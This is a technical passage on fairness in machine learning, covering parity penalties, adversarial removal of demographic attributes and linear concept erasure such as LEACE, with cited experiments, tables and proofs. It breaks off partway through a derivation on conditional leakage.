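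Hair length is an unlikely input for a real hiring model, so Lipton and colleagues repeated the test on about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at nearly the same rate, so they simulated past discrimination by changing a quarter of the admitted women's labels to rejections. The other features predicted gender only weakly, with an area under the curve of 0.59. The penalized model still tended to move applicants with features more typical of women towards admission and those with features more typical of men towards rejection. It newly rejected 43 people in the test half of the data, including 5 women whose features were more typical of male applicants.

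The penalty raised the admission rate for women from 71.4 to 77.6 percent of the rate for men, and could not raise it further. Group-specific thresholds gave 78.3 percent at the same accuracy, and close to 100 percent with a loss of less than one point of accuracy. Thresholds had a larger advantage on a public dataset where the task was to predict which customers would leave a company. The penalty raised the ratio between married and unmarried customers from 49 to 84 percent, while thresholds reached 100 percent at the same accuracy.

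### Any amount of penalty creates the incentive

These experiments used simple classifiers, and another model might have equalized its predictions without estimating gender. Lipton and colleagues conjectured that doing so would not be the best strategy. In *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, Divol and Gaucher (2024) proved the conjecture for two groups and models that predict a number, such as a salary. They credit earlier work with the proof for yes-or-no decisions.

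Under mild conditions, the most accurate predictor that satisfies parity depends on a person's features x through only two quantities. One is the best prediction without any constraint. The other is proportional to

Δ(x) = P(A = 1 | x) / P(A = 1) − P(A = 0 | x) / P(A = 0)

which is positive if the features make group 1 more likely than it is in the whole population, and negative if they make it less likely. In other words, the second quantity is an estimate of the attribute.

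Divol and Gaucher also show that broken rankings like those in the hiring simulation are unavoidable when the best unconstrained predictor violates parity and no combination of features determines a person's group with certainty. Any predictor that satisfies parity must then change the ranking within groups. For some pairs of people in the same group whom the unconstrained predictor ranked differently, it must either reverse their order or give both the same prediction.

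To see why, suppose a predictor satisfies parity and keeps the order within each group without creating ties. A woman at the 80th percentile of women's predictions gets the same prediction as a man at the 80th percentile of men's. Because the order is unchanged, both are also at the 80th percentile of their group in the unconstrained prediction. The unconstrained prediction depends only on features, and the same features can belong to a man or a woman, so its value at the 80th percentile must be the same for both groups. The same argument applies at every percentile, so the unconstrained predictor must already satisfy parity.

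A weak penalty has the same effect on a smaller scale. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, worked out the best predictor for two common penalties at every strength λ. The solution matches people whose features point to one group with people whose features point to the other. With a penalty on squared distances between predictions, it moves the first person's prediction towards the second's by

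λd₁(h₂ − h₁) / (1 + λ(d₁ + d₂))

where h₁ and h₂ are the two people's unconstrained predictions, and d₁ and d₂ are the sizes of Δ for each. For any λ above zero, the correction depends on how strongly a person's features indicate their group. Someone whose features indicate neither group has d₁ = 0 and keeps their original prediction.

Generali Lince and colleagues note that guessing each person's group and correcting as if the guess were right generally fails to produce parity. In the skill example, the best linear guess of A from the proxy is 0.8P. Subtracting that guess from S leaves a covariance of 0.2 with A. The best predictor must also allow for the uncertainty of the guess, so the weight on skill falls to 0.8.

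### Penalized image classifiers encode the attribute more clearly

The theorems describe the best possible predictor, which a trained network may not find. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, examined what networks actually learn. They used CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels such as "smiling", "young" and "male". They formed 72 pairs from nine of these labels, using one label in each pair as the prediction target and the other as the protected attribute.

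For every pair, they trained ResNet50, a standard image network, at twelve penalty strengths from 0 to 30. The penalty was the squared gap between the groups' average predictions. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe to predict the protected attribute from its last layer.

In 71 of the 72 pairs, the probe's accuracy tended to rise as the penalty grew stronger. This trend was statistically significant in 62 pairs, and the single negative trend was not significant. When the network predicted "attractive" with gender as the protected attribute, the probe's accuracy rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98 percent. Lohaus and colleagues excluded networks that had collapsed to making the same prediction for nearly everyone, so those networks did not affect the trend.

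Results were broadly similar with other networks, data and methods. Probe accuracy also tended to rise in MobileNetV3-Small, a much smaller network, and for race and gender on FairFace, a second set of photographs. Penalizing the absolute gap instead of the squared gap produced significant increases less often. Lohaus and colleagues also tried "massaging", which adds no penalty but changes training labels near the cutoff to make the two groups' rates of positive labels more equal. It too made the attribute easier to read, especially when the attribute was gender. The goal of parity, rather than one particular penalty, therefore seems to push the model to infer the attribute.

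The last layer probably changes because the output is a weighted sum of that layer's values. To correct its predictions by group at this step, the network needs the layer to contain a group signal that a weighted sum can pick up, which is the kind of signal a linear probe detects.

### Do the networks treat people differently by apparent gender?

A successful probe does not prove use, so Lohaus and colleagues built a network that openly used the attribute and compared its decisions with those of the penalized networks. Their network has two output layers, or heads, that share one representation H. The first head, f, predicts the label, and the second, g, predicts the attribute:

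f = w_f · H + b_f

g = w_g · H + b_g

Nothing in this training discourages the network from learning the attribute. Afterwards, the researchers combine the heads into a single score,

F = f + a₁g + a₂ = (w_f + a₁w_g) · H + (b_f + a₁b_g + a₂)

and accept a person if F is above zero. The second form shows that the two heads collapse into one ordinary head, so the finished network has the same architecture as a penalized one. The researchers choose a₁ and a₂ by searching for the most accurate combination that keeps the gap in acceptance rates below a chosen limit.

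This network applies group-specific thresholds. For gender, g is nearly always close to 0 or 1. If g is 0, the network accepts people with f above −a₂, and if g is 1, it accepts those with f above −(a₁ + a₂). When Lohaus and colleagues required the gap to fall by 80 percent, the merged network predicted "attractive" with 77.0 percent accuracy. Lipton and colleagues' thresholds, which need each person's true gender at decision time, reached 77.2 percent. The penalized ResNet50 reduced the gap that much on only one of eight tasks.

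Lohaus and colleagues then chose a₁ and a₂ to imitate each penalized network that predicted "attractive". The imitation disagreed with the original about as often as two penalized networks with different random starting weights did with each other. Conversely, removing a multiple of g from a penalized network's score recovered an unpenalized network's decisions about as closely as retraining would. On this task, the penalty had much the same effect on decisions as adding a correction for apparent gender.

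The researchers used the imitation to test how decisions would change if a person appeared to belong to the other group. For each person, they replaced the value of g with the median value for the other gender and left f unchanged. With the strongest penalties, this changed about 30 percent of decisions, compared with about 7 percent from retraining with a new random seed. The share of changed decisions grew as the gap between the groups shrank, and it reached 35 percent under massaging.

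The result was less clear for smile detection. The penalty reduced the gap only from 15 to 10 percentage points, and swapping g changed few decisions. Lohaus and colleagues say it is hard to tell in such cases whether the network treats people differently by gender.

The swap test has two weaknesses as evidence that the penalized network uses gender. It changes the imitation, not the penalized network, which could reach similar decisions in another way. It also holds f fixed, although f may depend on gender. Suppose an unpenalized network scores women higher because they are women, and the penalized network subtracts an equal amount from everyone it recognizes as a woman. The two effects cancel, so changing the person's apparent gender would leave the final decision unchanged. The swap would still change the imitation's decision, because it removes the subtraction but keeps the original bonus.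 Researchers would have to alter the photographs and rerun the penalized network to tell whether it uses gender in a new way or cancels an old use, though it would be inferring gender in either case.

### Later measurements

Lohaus and colleagues limit their conclusion to some methods on some datasets. They do not expect the same result in the final layer for methods that act on the representation itself, because these methods train the network to remove the information that an output penalty leaves in place. They leave open whether such networks still infer the attribute in earlier layers.

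Evidence from 2026 on output penalties is mixed. *FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on the representations that several fair classifiers use for their predictions. The table shows the probes' balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on each group. Guessing scores 50 percent for gender on the Adult census data and 33 percent for three racial groups on the UTKFace photographs.

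| Training method | Adult, linear probe | Adult, nonlinear probe | UTKFace, linear probe | UTKFace, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 71.7 | 79.1 | 69.4 | 68.2 |
| HSIC penalty on the output | 72.0 | 78.6 | 64.8 | 62.2 |
| Penalty on the gap between groups | 73.7 | 79.5 | not applicable | not applicable |

On Adult, the penalties barely changed how well the probes could read gender. On UTKFace, the HSIC penalty made race somewhat harder to read, contrary to the pattern Lohaus and colleagues found, but the linear probe's accuracy was still nearly twice the guessing rate. These results come from one penalty setting per method, so they cannot show whether probe accuracy rises with penalty strength. They show that an output penalty does not always make the attribute easier to read, but no penalty came close to removing it on either dataset.

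Penalties on the representation often remove much more information about the attribute, as Lohaus and colleagues expected. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (August 2026), adversarial removal lowered a linear probe's area under the curve from 0.746 to 0.542. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports a fall from 0.93 to between 0.56 and 0.58 on Adult, for both linear and nonlinear probes. But among people with the same correct label, a probe still reached as much as 0.85, so someone who knows the label can still infer the attribute from a representation that barely predicts it across the whole population.

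Shkabrii and colleagues' own method shows that even a penalty on the representation can leave the attribute readable. It splits the representation in two, applies an HSIC penalty to one part and gives the classifier only that part. On CelebA, with "attractive" as the label, this cut the gap in prediction rates between men and women from 52.8 to 18.3 percentage points. Yet a linear probe predicted gender from the penalized part with 88.2 percent accuracy, compared with 85.7 percent from the whole representation of an unpenalized network. A nonlinear probe reached 94.5 percent.

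## Does adversarial training remove the attribute from the representation?

Adversarial training usually removes some of the information about an attribute from a representation, but rarely all of it. Even when the adversary, the network that predicts the attribute during training, fails, a newly trained classifier can often recover the attribute from the same representation. The adversary's failure is therefore weak evidence that the information has been removed.

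### Training an encoder against an adversary

The method trains three networks at once:

- The encoder turns the input X into the representation H.
- The task classifier predicts the label Y from H.
- The adversary predicts the attribute A from H.

Let L_task and L_adv be the losses of the two predictions. Training changes the adversary's weights to lower L_adv. It changes the weights of the encoder and the task classifier to lower

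L_task − λ · L_adv

so the encoder's own loss falls when the adversary's predictions get worse.

Networks learn from gradients, which show how a loss would change if a weight rose slightly. A training step runs forwards through the layers to make predictions, then backwards to compute the gradients, and moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. For L_adv, the encoder has to move in the opposite direction. Developers achieve this with a gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. On the way forward, the layer passes H on unchanged. On the way back, it multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ. If θ stands for the encoder's weights and μ for the step size, each step is

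θ ← θ − μ(∂L_task/∂θ − λ · ∂L_adv/∂θ)

Suppose λ is 1 and the adversary's loss has a gradient of −0.3 with respect to one number in H, so raising the number would help the adversary. Ordinary training would change the encoder to raise it. The layer turns −0.3 into 0.3, so training lowers the number instead.

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) introduced the gradient reversal layer in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. In domain adaptation, developers train a model on one kind of data, such as synthetic images, and use it on another, such as photographs. Their adversary predicted which kind of data an example came from. They noted that its loss measures the difference between the representations of the two kinds only if the adversary is optimal, and that these representations keep changing during training.

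### A new classifier recovers what the adversary misses

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested whether developers can trust the adversary's score. They trained small recurrent networks, which read text word by word, on two tasks. One was to predict whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis, which the researchers had deleted. The other was to predict whether a tweet had mentioned another user. They tried to remove the race, gender and age of the tweet's author from the representation.

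They balanced the data so that each group wrote half of the tweets in each task category. Guessing therefore gave 50 percent accuracy on everything, and knowing the attribute did not help with the task. The groups also had equal base rates, so Zhao and Gordon's proof that demographic parity reduces accuracy did not apply. An encoder could in principle have dropped the attribute without losing accuracy.

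In the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy at predicting race soon fell to about 50 percent and stayed there; after 50 passes through the data, it was 49.0 percent. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its representations, using the same architecture as the adversary and the same data. This classifier reached 56.0 percent accuracy. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, accuracy was 59.7 percent.

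The next table compares this leakage, the accuracy of a newly trained classifier, with the leakage from encoders trained without an adversary.

| Task | Attribute | Leakage without adversary | Leakage with adversary | Above-chance accuracy removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 59 percent |
| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 39 percent |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 16 percent |
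| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 22 percent |

The adversary reduced leakage in all four cases but did not eliminate it, and task accuracy fell by less than three points. The adversary's own accuracy was around 50 percent each time, which by itself would have suggested complete removal. The leakage figures measure what the representation encodes, not what the task classifier uses, and adversarial removal can even make a classifier use an attribute it had ignored.

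Elazar and Goldberg also tried to strengthen the adversary. They enlarged its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, varied the weight λ from 0.5 to 5, and trained up to five adversaries at once. The table shows the lowest leakage from each approach.

| Approach | Race (sentiment task) | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversary | 56.0 | 58.5 | 57.3 |
| Larger adversary | 56.2 | 55.4 | 54.3 |
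| Different weight | 56.8 | 54.9 | 53.2 |
| Several adversaries | 54.8 | 54.1 | 55.7 |

No approach worked best for every attribute, and combining them did not help. The table also overstates how well they worked, because it reports the best of several settings, chosen after the results were known. Stronger adversarial training sometimes increased leakage. With λ at 3, race leakage in the sentiment task rose to 60.2 percent. With λ at 5, or with ten adversaries, the network could not learn the task.

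Race leaked even from the tweets the encoder had trained on. A new classifier trained on most of those tweets still identified the author's race in 62.2 percent of the rest. Rare words explain part of the leakage. Tweets that the new classifiers consistently got right contained rarer words than tweets on which they did no better than chance. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that such words appear too rarely in training for the encoder to lose their association with one group. But most of the leakage came from the recurrent part of the encoder, not from its word vectors.

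### Why an adversary at chance proves little

Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, explain the problem in terms of information. The uncertainty about A that remains once H is known equals the loss of the best possible predictor. A real adversary can only do as well or worse, so its loss shows only that

information about A in H ≥ entropy(A) − L_adv

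For two equally common groups, the entropy of A is 1 bit. An adversary that gives everyone a 50 percent probability also has a loss of 1 bit, so by the formula, H contains at least zero bits about A. That is true of every representation, including one that contains A itself. Developers who want to guarantee that H contains little information about A need an upper bound, but the adversary's loss provides only a lower bound.

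A weak adversary is one reason for the gap. Suppose H consists of a coin toss B and A xor B. A linear adversary trained in the usual way predicts a probability of 50 percent for everyone, while a network with a hidden layer can compute A exactly. But limited capacity cannot explain the gap in Elazar and Goldberg's experiment, because the new classifier had the same architecture as the adversary.

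Their new classifier had an advantage because it learned from a frozen encoder, while the adversary's encoder kept changing. A toy model shows how much this can matter. Let A be −1 or 1, let the encoder output H = sA, and let the adversary predict A as the sign of uH, where s is the encoder's only weight and u is the adversary's.

1. At first, s and u are both positive, and the adversary is always right.
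2. Training the encoder makes s negative, and the adversary is always wrong.
3. Training the adversary makes u negative too, and it is always right again.
4. Training the encoder makes s positive, and the cycle continues.

The adversary is right half the time on average over the cycle. But A can be predicted perfectly from H except when s passes through zero, and a new classifier would learn to do this from a few examples with s frozen. A large network could have many such features at different points in their cycles, which would keep the adversary's accuracy near 50 percent throughout.

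According to *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations* (2020), such cycles can occur whatever the adversary's capacity, even if developers train it fully before each change to the encoder. The encoder may also learn to evade the particular adversary it faces without removing the information. To counter this, the paper used five or ten adversaries on image data and occasionally restarted some of them at random. Elazar and Goldberg had also tried restarting their adversary at intervals, without success.

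### Does the leakage carry over to new people?

A new classifier can also overstate what a representation reveals. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Elazar co-wrote, repeated the gender and age experiments and tested the new classifiers more widely. On tweets from the original dataset by people who were not in the training data, accuracy was 53.7 percent for gender and 53.5 percent for age. On newly collected tweets by 100 other people, accuracy for gender was 52.6 percent, not significantly better than chance. Most results on blogs, hotel reviews and other social media were also near 50 percent, although accuracy for age reached 55.1 percent on blogs.

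The classifiers mostly failed to generalize to other samples, even when the encoder had been trained without an adversary. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had learned patterns specific to one sample, which would not bias the model's decisions about new people.

Such patterns may arise because a classifier recognizes individual people. *TEMPER* (2026) points out that an attacker can infer someone's gender by matching their face to a labelled image of the same person. In the Twitter experiments, the gender and age data came from only 436 users, with up to 1,000 tweets each, so a classifier could have learned individual users' habits instead of anything common to men or to women. Tests of leakage should therefore use people who are not in the classifier's training data.

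Barrett and colleagues did not repeat the race experiments, and they say their results do not contradict the finding that adversarial removal can fail. The race results are therefore the stronger evidence. But an earlier model assigned the race labels partly from the words in the tweets, which makes race unusually easy to recover from this text.

### Overlearning and stronger penalties

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, argue that a model cannot learn some tasks without also learning to recognize the attribute. They call this overlearning. For example, they trained networks to tell men from women using faces of a single race. They then tested whether a new classifier could identify which of four races a person belonged to from the networks' representations of other photographs. Accuracy was 60.8 to 62.0 percent, almost the same as for a network trained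 on all the races (62.2 percent) and well above guessing (42.5 percent). An adversary could not have prevented this, because it would have had no examples of the other races to learn from.

Song and Shmatikov also developed a way to recover attributes after adversarial training. The attacker needs labelled examples and access to the encoder's output, and proceeds as follows:

1. Train a separate network to predict the attribute from the original inputs.
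2. Train a small network, T, to convert the censored representation of each example into the separate network's representation of it.
3. Train a classifier to predict the attribute from T's output.
4. For a new person, apply T and the classifier to the censored representation alone.

The table shows the accuracy of predicting the attribute in four of their experiments.

| Task | Attribute | Guessing | No adversary | With adversary | With adversary, after conversion |
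|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a face | Race | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 59.4 |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Type of scene | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 19.7 |
| Score of a Yelp review | Author | 15.9 | 33.1 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| Mortality risk from medical records | Age range | 16.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 32.6 |

For race and review authorship, the conversion restored about 70 percent of the accuracy that the adversary had removed. T receives only the censored representation, so it can't add information about a new person. The information must already have been there, in a form that the direct attack failed to extract. Even a new classifier's accuracy is therefore only a lower limit on how much a representation reveals.

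Raising the weight of the adversarial penalty did not stop the leakage. On one set of faces and on tweets, it hurt performance on the main task and reduced leakage slightly or not at all. In the race and Yelp experiments in the table, it increased leakage. Song and Shmatikov suggest that the simulated adversary may have dominated the rest of the training.

Lohaus and colleagues left open whether a network still infers the attribute in its earlier layers. Song and Shmatikov's experiments bear on this question. They trained a gender classifier with an adversary on its last layer, then reused its first three layers to identify individual people. With little new training data, the reused network was 6 to 7 percentage points more accurate than one trained from scratch, so the early layers had kept features useful for identifying people. An adversary on an early layer could block this kind of reuse,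 but at full strength it lowered gender accuracy by up to 45 percentage points.

Some methods don't use an adversary. Moyer and colleagues penalize all the information that H carries about the input, while training a decoder to reconstruct the input from H and A together. The decoder already receives A, so storing A in H increases the penalty without improving the reconstruction. On the Adult census data, a new classifier predicted gender from their representation with 77.6 percent accuracy, compared with 88.8 percent for an adversarial method and 67.5 percent for guessing. In Song and Shmatikov's tests, this approach reduced the accuracy of predicting the scene type to 2.3 percent, close to guessing, and lowered performance on the main task by less than two points. But it did no better than the adversary at removing race.

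### Later adversarial methods

Better adversarial methods have since come much closer to chance. In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), the encoder is BERT, a pretrained language model. A small network called the scrubber processes BERT's output before the task classifier and the adversary receive it. Training changes BERT, the scrubber and the task classifier to lower

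L_task − λ₁ · entropy(Â) + λ₂ · P(true group)

where Â is the adversary's prediction and P(true group) is the probability it gives to the correct group. The entropy term rewards uncertainty instead of error. This matters because an adversary that is always wrong about a two-group attribute reveals as much as one that is always right. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues ran into this problem with the last term. When there were two groups, the adversary learned to predict the wrong one, and a new classifier could still recover the attribute. They therefore set λ₂ to zero except on a dataset with three gender labels.

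The scrubber's output provably does not leak the attribute if training converges, the adversary's loss is convex in its weights, and the adversary predicts the attribute as well as possible. The last two conditions are hard to meet together, because a linear adversary has a convex loss but can miss nonlinear traces of the attribute, while a deeper network that can find more of them has a non-convex loss. Training also won't converge if the scrubber and adversary cycle.

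The experiments covered eight datasets of dialogue, tweets and biographies. For attributes with two groups, a new classifier predicted the attribute with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 59 to 82 without an adversary and 41 to 58 with the scrubber. Random guessing scores 50. Three of the tests used the same tasks as Elazar and Goldberg. The table gives leakage in percentage points above chance, using Elazar and Goldberg's results with five adversaries.

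| Attribute | Recurrent network, no adversary | Recurrent network, five adversaries | BERT, no adversary | BERT with scrubber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 14.5 | 4.8 | 31.2 | 8.2 |
| Gender | 10.1 | 4.1 | 18.5 | 0.8 |
| Age | 9.4 | 5.7 | 10.1 | 4.7 |

The scrubber removed a larger share of the leakage in every case. More information about race remained than in the older experiment, but BERT had encoded far more to begin with. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points on the sentiment task and hardly changed on the mention task.

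The improvement applies only to the scrubber's output. A classifier predicting race scored 69.7 on BERT's output before the scrubber and 58.2 after it. A classifier predicting age scored 62.4 on BERT's output, slightly higher than the 59.0 it scored when the model was trained without an adversary. The complete model therefore still inferred these attributes, and the scrubber then removed most of the evidence. The new classifiers were also off-the-shelf networks with default settings, so an attack like Song and Shmatikov's might recover more.

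Removal was again partial in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026). They trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity, with an adversary that predicted each animal's sex, the tissue, the measuring platform and the source study. To keep the adversary strong, they updated it five times for every two adversarial updates of the encoder. The adversary's loss rose and then levelled off, as if the encoder had removed the attributes.

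After adversarial training, a logistic regression trained on the frozen representation still recovered considerable information about the attributes. Leakage tended to fall as the adversarial penalty grew, but not steadily. Paul and colleagues suggest that removal is especially likely to be incomplete when the adversary has limited capacity or the attributes correlate with the target. Neither condition seems necessary for leakage. Their adversary was a deeper network than the logistic regression, which recovered information the adversary had missed. In Elazar and Goldberg's balanced tweets, race leaked even though it was uncorrelated with the task.

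## Can an attribute erased from a representation be recovered later?

A classifier can often recover an attribute erased from a representation, because each erasure method blocks only some ways of predicting it. Linear erasure guarantees that no linear probe can predict the attribute better than a constant guess. A nonlinear classifier may still recover it, as may a linear classifier with three or more classes or an attacker who knows the task label. Newer nonlinear methods remove much more of the attribute, but tests on large samples still detect traces of it.

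### Linear erasure without an adversary

Adversarial removal depends on how well two networks train against each other. Linear erasers avoid this dependence by editing the representations of an already trained model.

In an early method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), developers train a linear classifier to predict A from H and delete the directions in H that the classifier uses. They repeat this with new classifiers until these do no better than guessing. This can take many rounds, and the deletions also damage features that the task needs. In one test on the language model BERT, twenty rounds deleted 360 of 768 dimensions to remove information about a word's part of speech, but a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

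Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the rounds with a single formula, which deleted 17 dimensions in the same test. LEACE stands for least-squares concept erasure. It rests on a proof that the following statements are equivalent:

- No linear probe predicts A from H with a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. This is linear guardedness.
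- The average representation is the same in every group.
- Every number in H has zero covariance with A.
- Every linear score computed from H has the same average in every group.

A loss is convex if the loss of an average of several predictions is never higher than the average of their losses. Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

If all groups have the same average representation, a constant guess does at least as well as any linear probe. Replacing a probe's predictions for each group with their average cannot raise the loss, because the loss is convex. Since the probe is linear, that average is also its prediction for the group's average representation. This is the same for all groups, so the replacement amounts to a constant guess.

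Equal averages are also necessary. Start from the best constant guess for a two-group attribute, with all the probe's weights at zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights is then

−Cov(H, A) = −π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where π is the share of people with A = 1, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the groups' average representations. If these averages differ, the gradient isn't zero, and a small change to the weights lowers the loss.

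### The smallest edit that equalizes the averages

Many edits equalize the averages, including one that sets every representation to zero. LEACE makes the linear edit with the smallest mean squared change:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the overall average representation. The matrix W rescales H so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions correlate. P then picks out the directions that covary with A, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Developers need to know A to fit the formula but not to apply it to new people.

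For a two-group attribute, the formula simplifies to

r(h) = h − c · (â(h) − ā) / Var(â)

where â(h) is the best linear guess of A from h, ā is its average, and c lists the covariance of each number in H with A. LEACE therefore removes from every number the part that this guess can predict.

Suppose A is −1 or 1 with equal odds, N is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and

H = (A + N, N)

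Only the first number covaries with A. Setting it to zero would remove A but also a copy of N, and the mean squared change would be 2. The best linear guess of A is the first number minus the second, which equals A exactly. LEACE subtracts this guess from the first number, which leaves (N, N) and makes the mean squared change only 1.

Belrose and colleagues tested the method on BERT's representations of short biographies. After erasure, linear classifiers could do no better than guess a person's gender. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted each person's profession fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent, and a measure of the gap between men and women in how often it recognized their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the profession classifier to the erased representations, accuracy rose to 78.1 percent and the gap rose to 0.158. Linear guardedness doesn't rule this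 out, because it doesn't require the average representations of men and women in the same profession to match.

### Erasing a concept from every layer of a language model

Erasing an attribute from one layer may not be enough, because later layers can rebuild it from any remaining nonlinear traces. Belrose and colleagues therefore applied LEACE to the input of every layer, which they call concept scrubbing. They fitted an eraser to the first layer, passed the edited representations to the second layer, fitted a new eraser there, and so on. Fitting all the erasers to the original model would not work, because each edit changes the input to later layers.

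They removed part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from seven language models and measured how well the models still predicted text. The table shows the loss in bits per byte for four of the models, where lower is better. The random edits removed the same number of directions, chosen at random. SAL is an older linear eraser that doesn't adjust for correlations between features.

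| Model | No edit | Random edits | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Random edits barely changed the loss, while LEACE raised it severalfold in every model. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. Because this result comes from an intervention, it is evidence that the models use the information and don't just encode it. The size of the effect is less certain. SAL does more damage to other features, so an experiment with SAL alone would have overstated the models' reliance. LEACE may overstate it too, at least for Pythia 12B. After the erasure, that model performed worse than a predictor based only on token frequencies,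 which suggests that it lost more than part of speech.

Part of speech is a broad concept that affects nearly every word. Belrose and colleagues say concept scrubbing still needs to be tested on much narrower concepts, with checks that the model's behaviour changes as expected.

### A linear classifier can reveal what a linear probe misses

A nonlinear network can sometimes recover an attribute A from a representation H that satisfies linear guardedness. For example, suppose H is a single number that is 1 or −1 with equal odds when A = 1, and 0 when A = 0. H averages 0 in both groups, so it satisfies linear guardedness, and LEACE would leave it unchanged. A linear probe trained on a convex loss learns to give H no weight, because any weight that helps when H is 1 hurts at least as much when H is −1. But the absolute value of H equals A, so a small nonlinear network can recover A perfectly.

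A linear classifier with three classes can do so too, for example by computing the scores H, 0.5 and −H and choosing the class with the highest score.

| A | H | Score of class 1 | Score of class 2 | Score of class 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | Class 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Class 2 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | Class 3 |

The classifier chooses class 2 exactly when A = 0. Each score is linear and has the same average in both groups, as linear guardedness requires. But picking the highest score is a nonlinear step, and it reveals A.

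Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, worked out when this can happen. A log-linear model is a linear classifier that turns its scores into probabilities, as logistic regression does. Developers had assumed that if such a model cannot predict A from H, then the choices of another linear classifier that receives H cannot reveal A either. Ravfogel and colleagues proved two versions of this claim for attributes with two groups and later classifiers with two classes:

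- The first version assumes that H gives *discretized* log-linear models less than a small amount ε of information about A. These models round every probability to δ or 1 − δ, depending on which side of one half it falls. The later classifier's choices then also give such models less than ε of information about A.
- The second version assumes that the two groups are equally large and that no linear classifier can predict A from H with an accuracy more than ε above guessing. The rate at which the later classifier chooses a class then differs between the groups by at most 2ε.

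Both proofs work because a two-class linear classifier only applies a cutoff to a linear score. Guessing A from its choice therefore amounts to applying a linear classifier to H, and the assumptions limit how well such a classifier can predict A. In the second version, if the classifier accepts the two groups at rates that differ by g, its choice predicts A with accuracy of at least 0.5 + g/2. The assumption limits this accuracy to 0.5 + ε, so g cannot exceed 2ε.

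The example does not meet either assumption for small ε, even though its group averages are equal. If the groups are equally large, guessing A = 1 whenever H is above 0.5 is right 75 percent of the time. If the same cutoff decided whom to accept, it would accept half of the people with A = 1 and nobody with A = 0. LEACE doesn't prevent such rules, because its guarantee covers convex losses, and the error rate of a cutoff is not convex. A binary classifier can therefore reveal an attribute that LEACE has erased.

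For classifiers with more classes, Ravfogel and colleagues proved that leakage can be nearly complete. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

1. No ordinary log-linear model gets more than a small amount of information about A from H.
2. Flat boundaries through the origin divide the space of representations into regions, and everyone in a region has the same value of A.
3. Nobody lies exactly on a boundary.

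A log-linear classifier with one class for each region can then reveal A almost perfectly through its outputs. The example satisfies the first assumption but not the other two, because the only boundary through the origin is H = 0, where everyone with A = 0 lies. Adding a second number that is always 1 fixes this, because boundaries through the origin can then separate the three values of H at 0.5 and −0.5. The extra number gives a linear probe no information about A.

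The second assumption is strict, so Ravfogel and colleagues also tested real representations. They used a linear eraser called RLACE to remove gender from BERT's representations of biographies. Classifiers trained to distinguish two professions then leaked little about gender. But when they trained a linear classifier to reveal gender through its choice of class, four to eight classes were enough to recover it almost completely. These classes didn't stand for professions, so the result doesn't show how much an ordinary profession classifier leaks.

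The result also applies to language models, which use a linear layer to choose each token from a vocabulary of thousands. The choice of token may not satisfy linear guardedness, even though the scores the layer computes do. Researchers had argued that this layer could not recover an erased concept because it is linear.

### The attribute can reappear once the label is known

Erasing an attribute across the whole population can also leave it readable among people with the same task label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this conditional leakage and proves it is sometimes unavoidable.

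Let β measure the association between the label and the attribute:

β = p₁ − p₀

where p₁ is the share of people with A = 1 whose label is Y = 1, and p₀ is the same share among people with A = 0. Take any linear score computed from H, and let its average be m₁ among people with Y = 1 and m₀ among people with Y = 0. Suppose there is no linear leakage within labels, so that people with the same label have the same average score whatever their value of A. The groups' overall averages are then

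p₁m₁ + (1 − p₁)m₀ for A = 1

p₀m₁ + (1 − p₀)m₀ for A = 0

and they differ by

β(m₁ − m₀)

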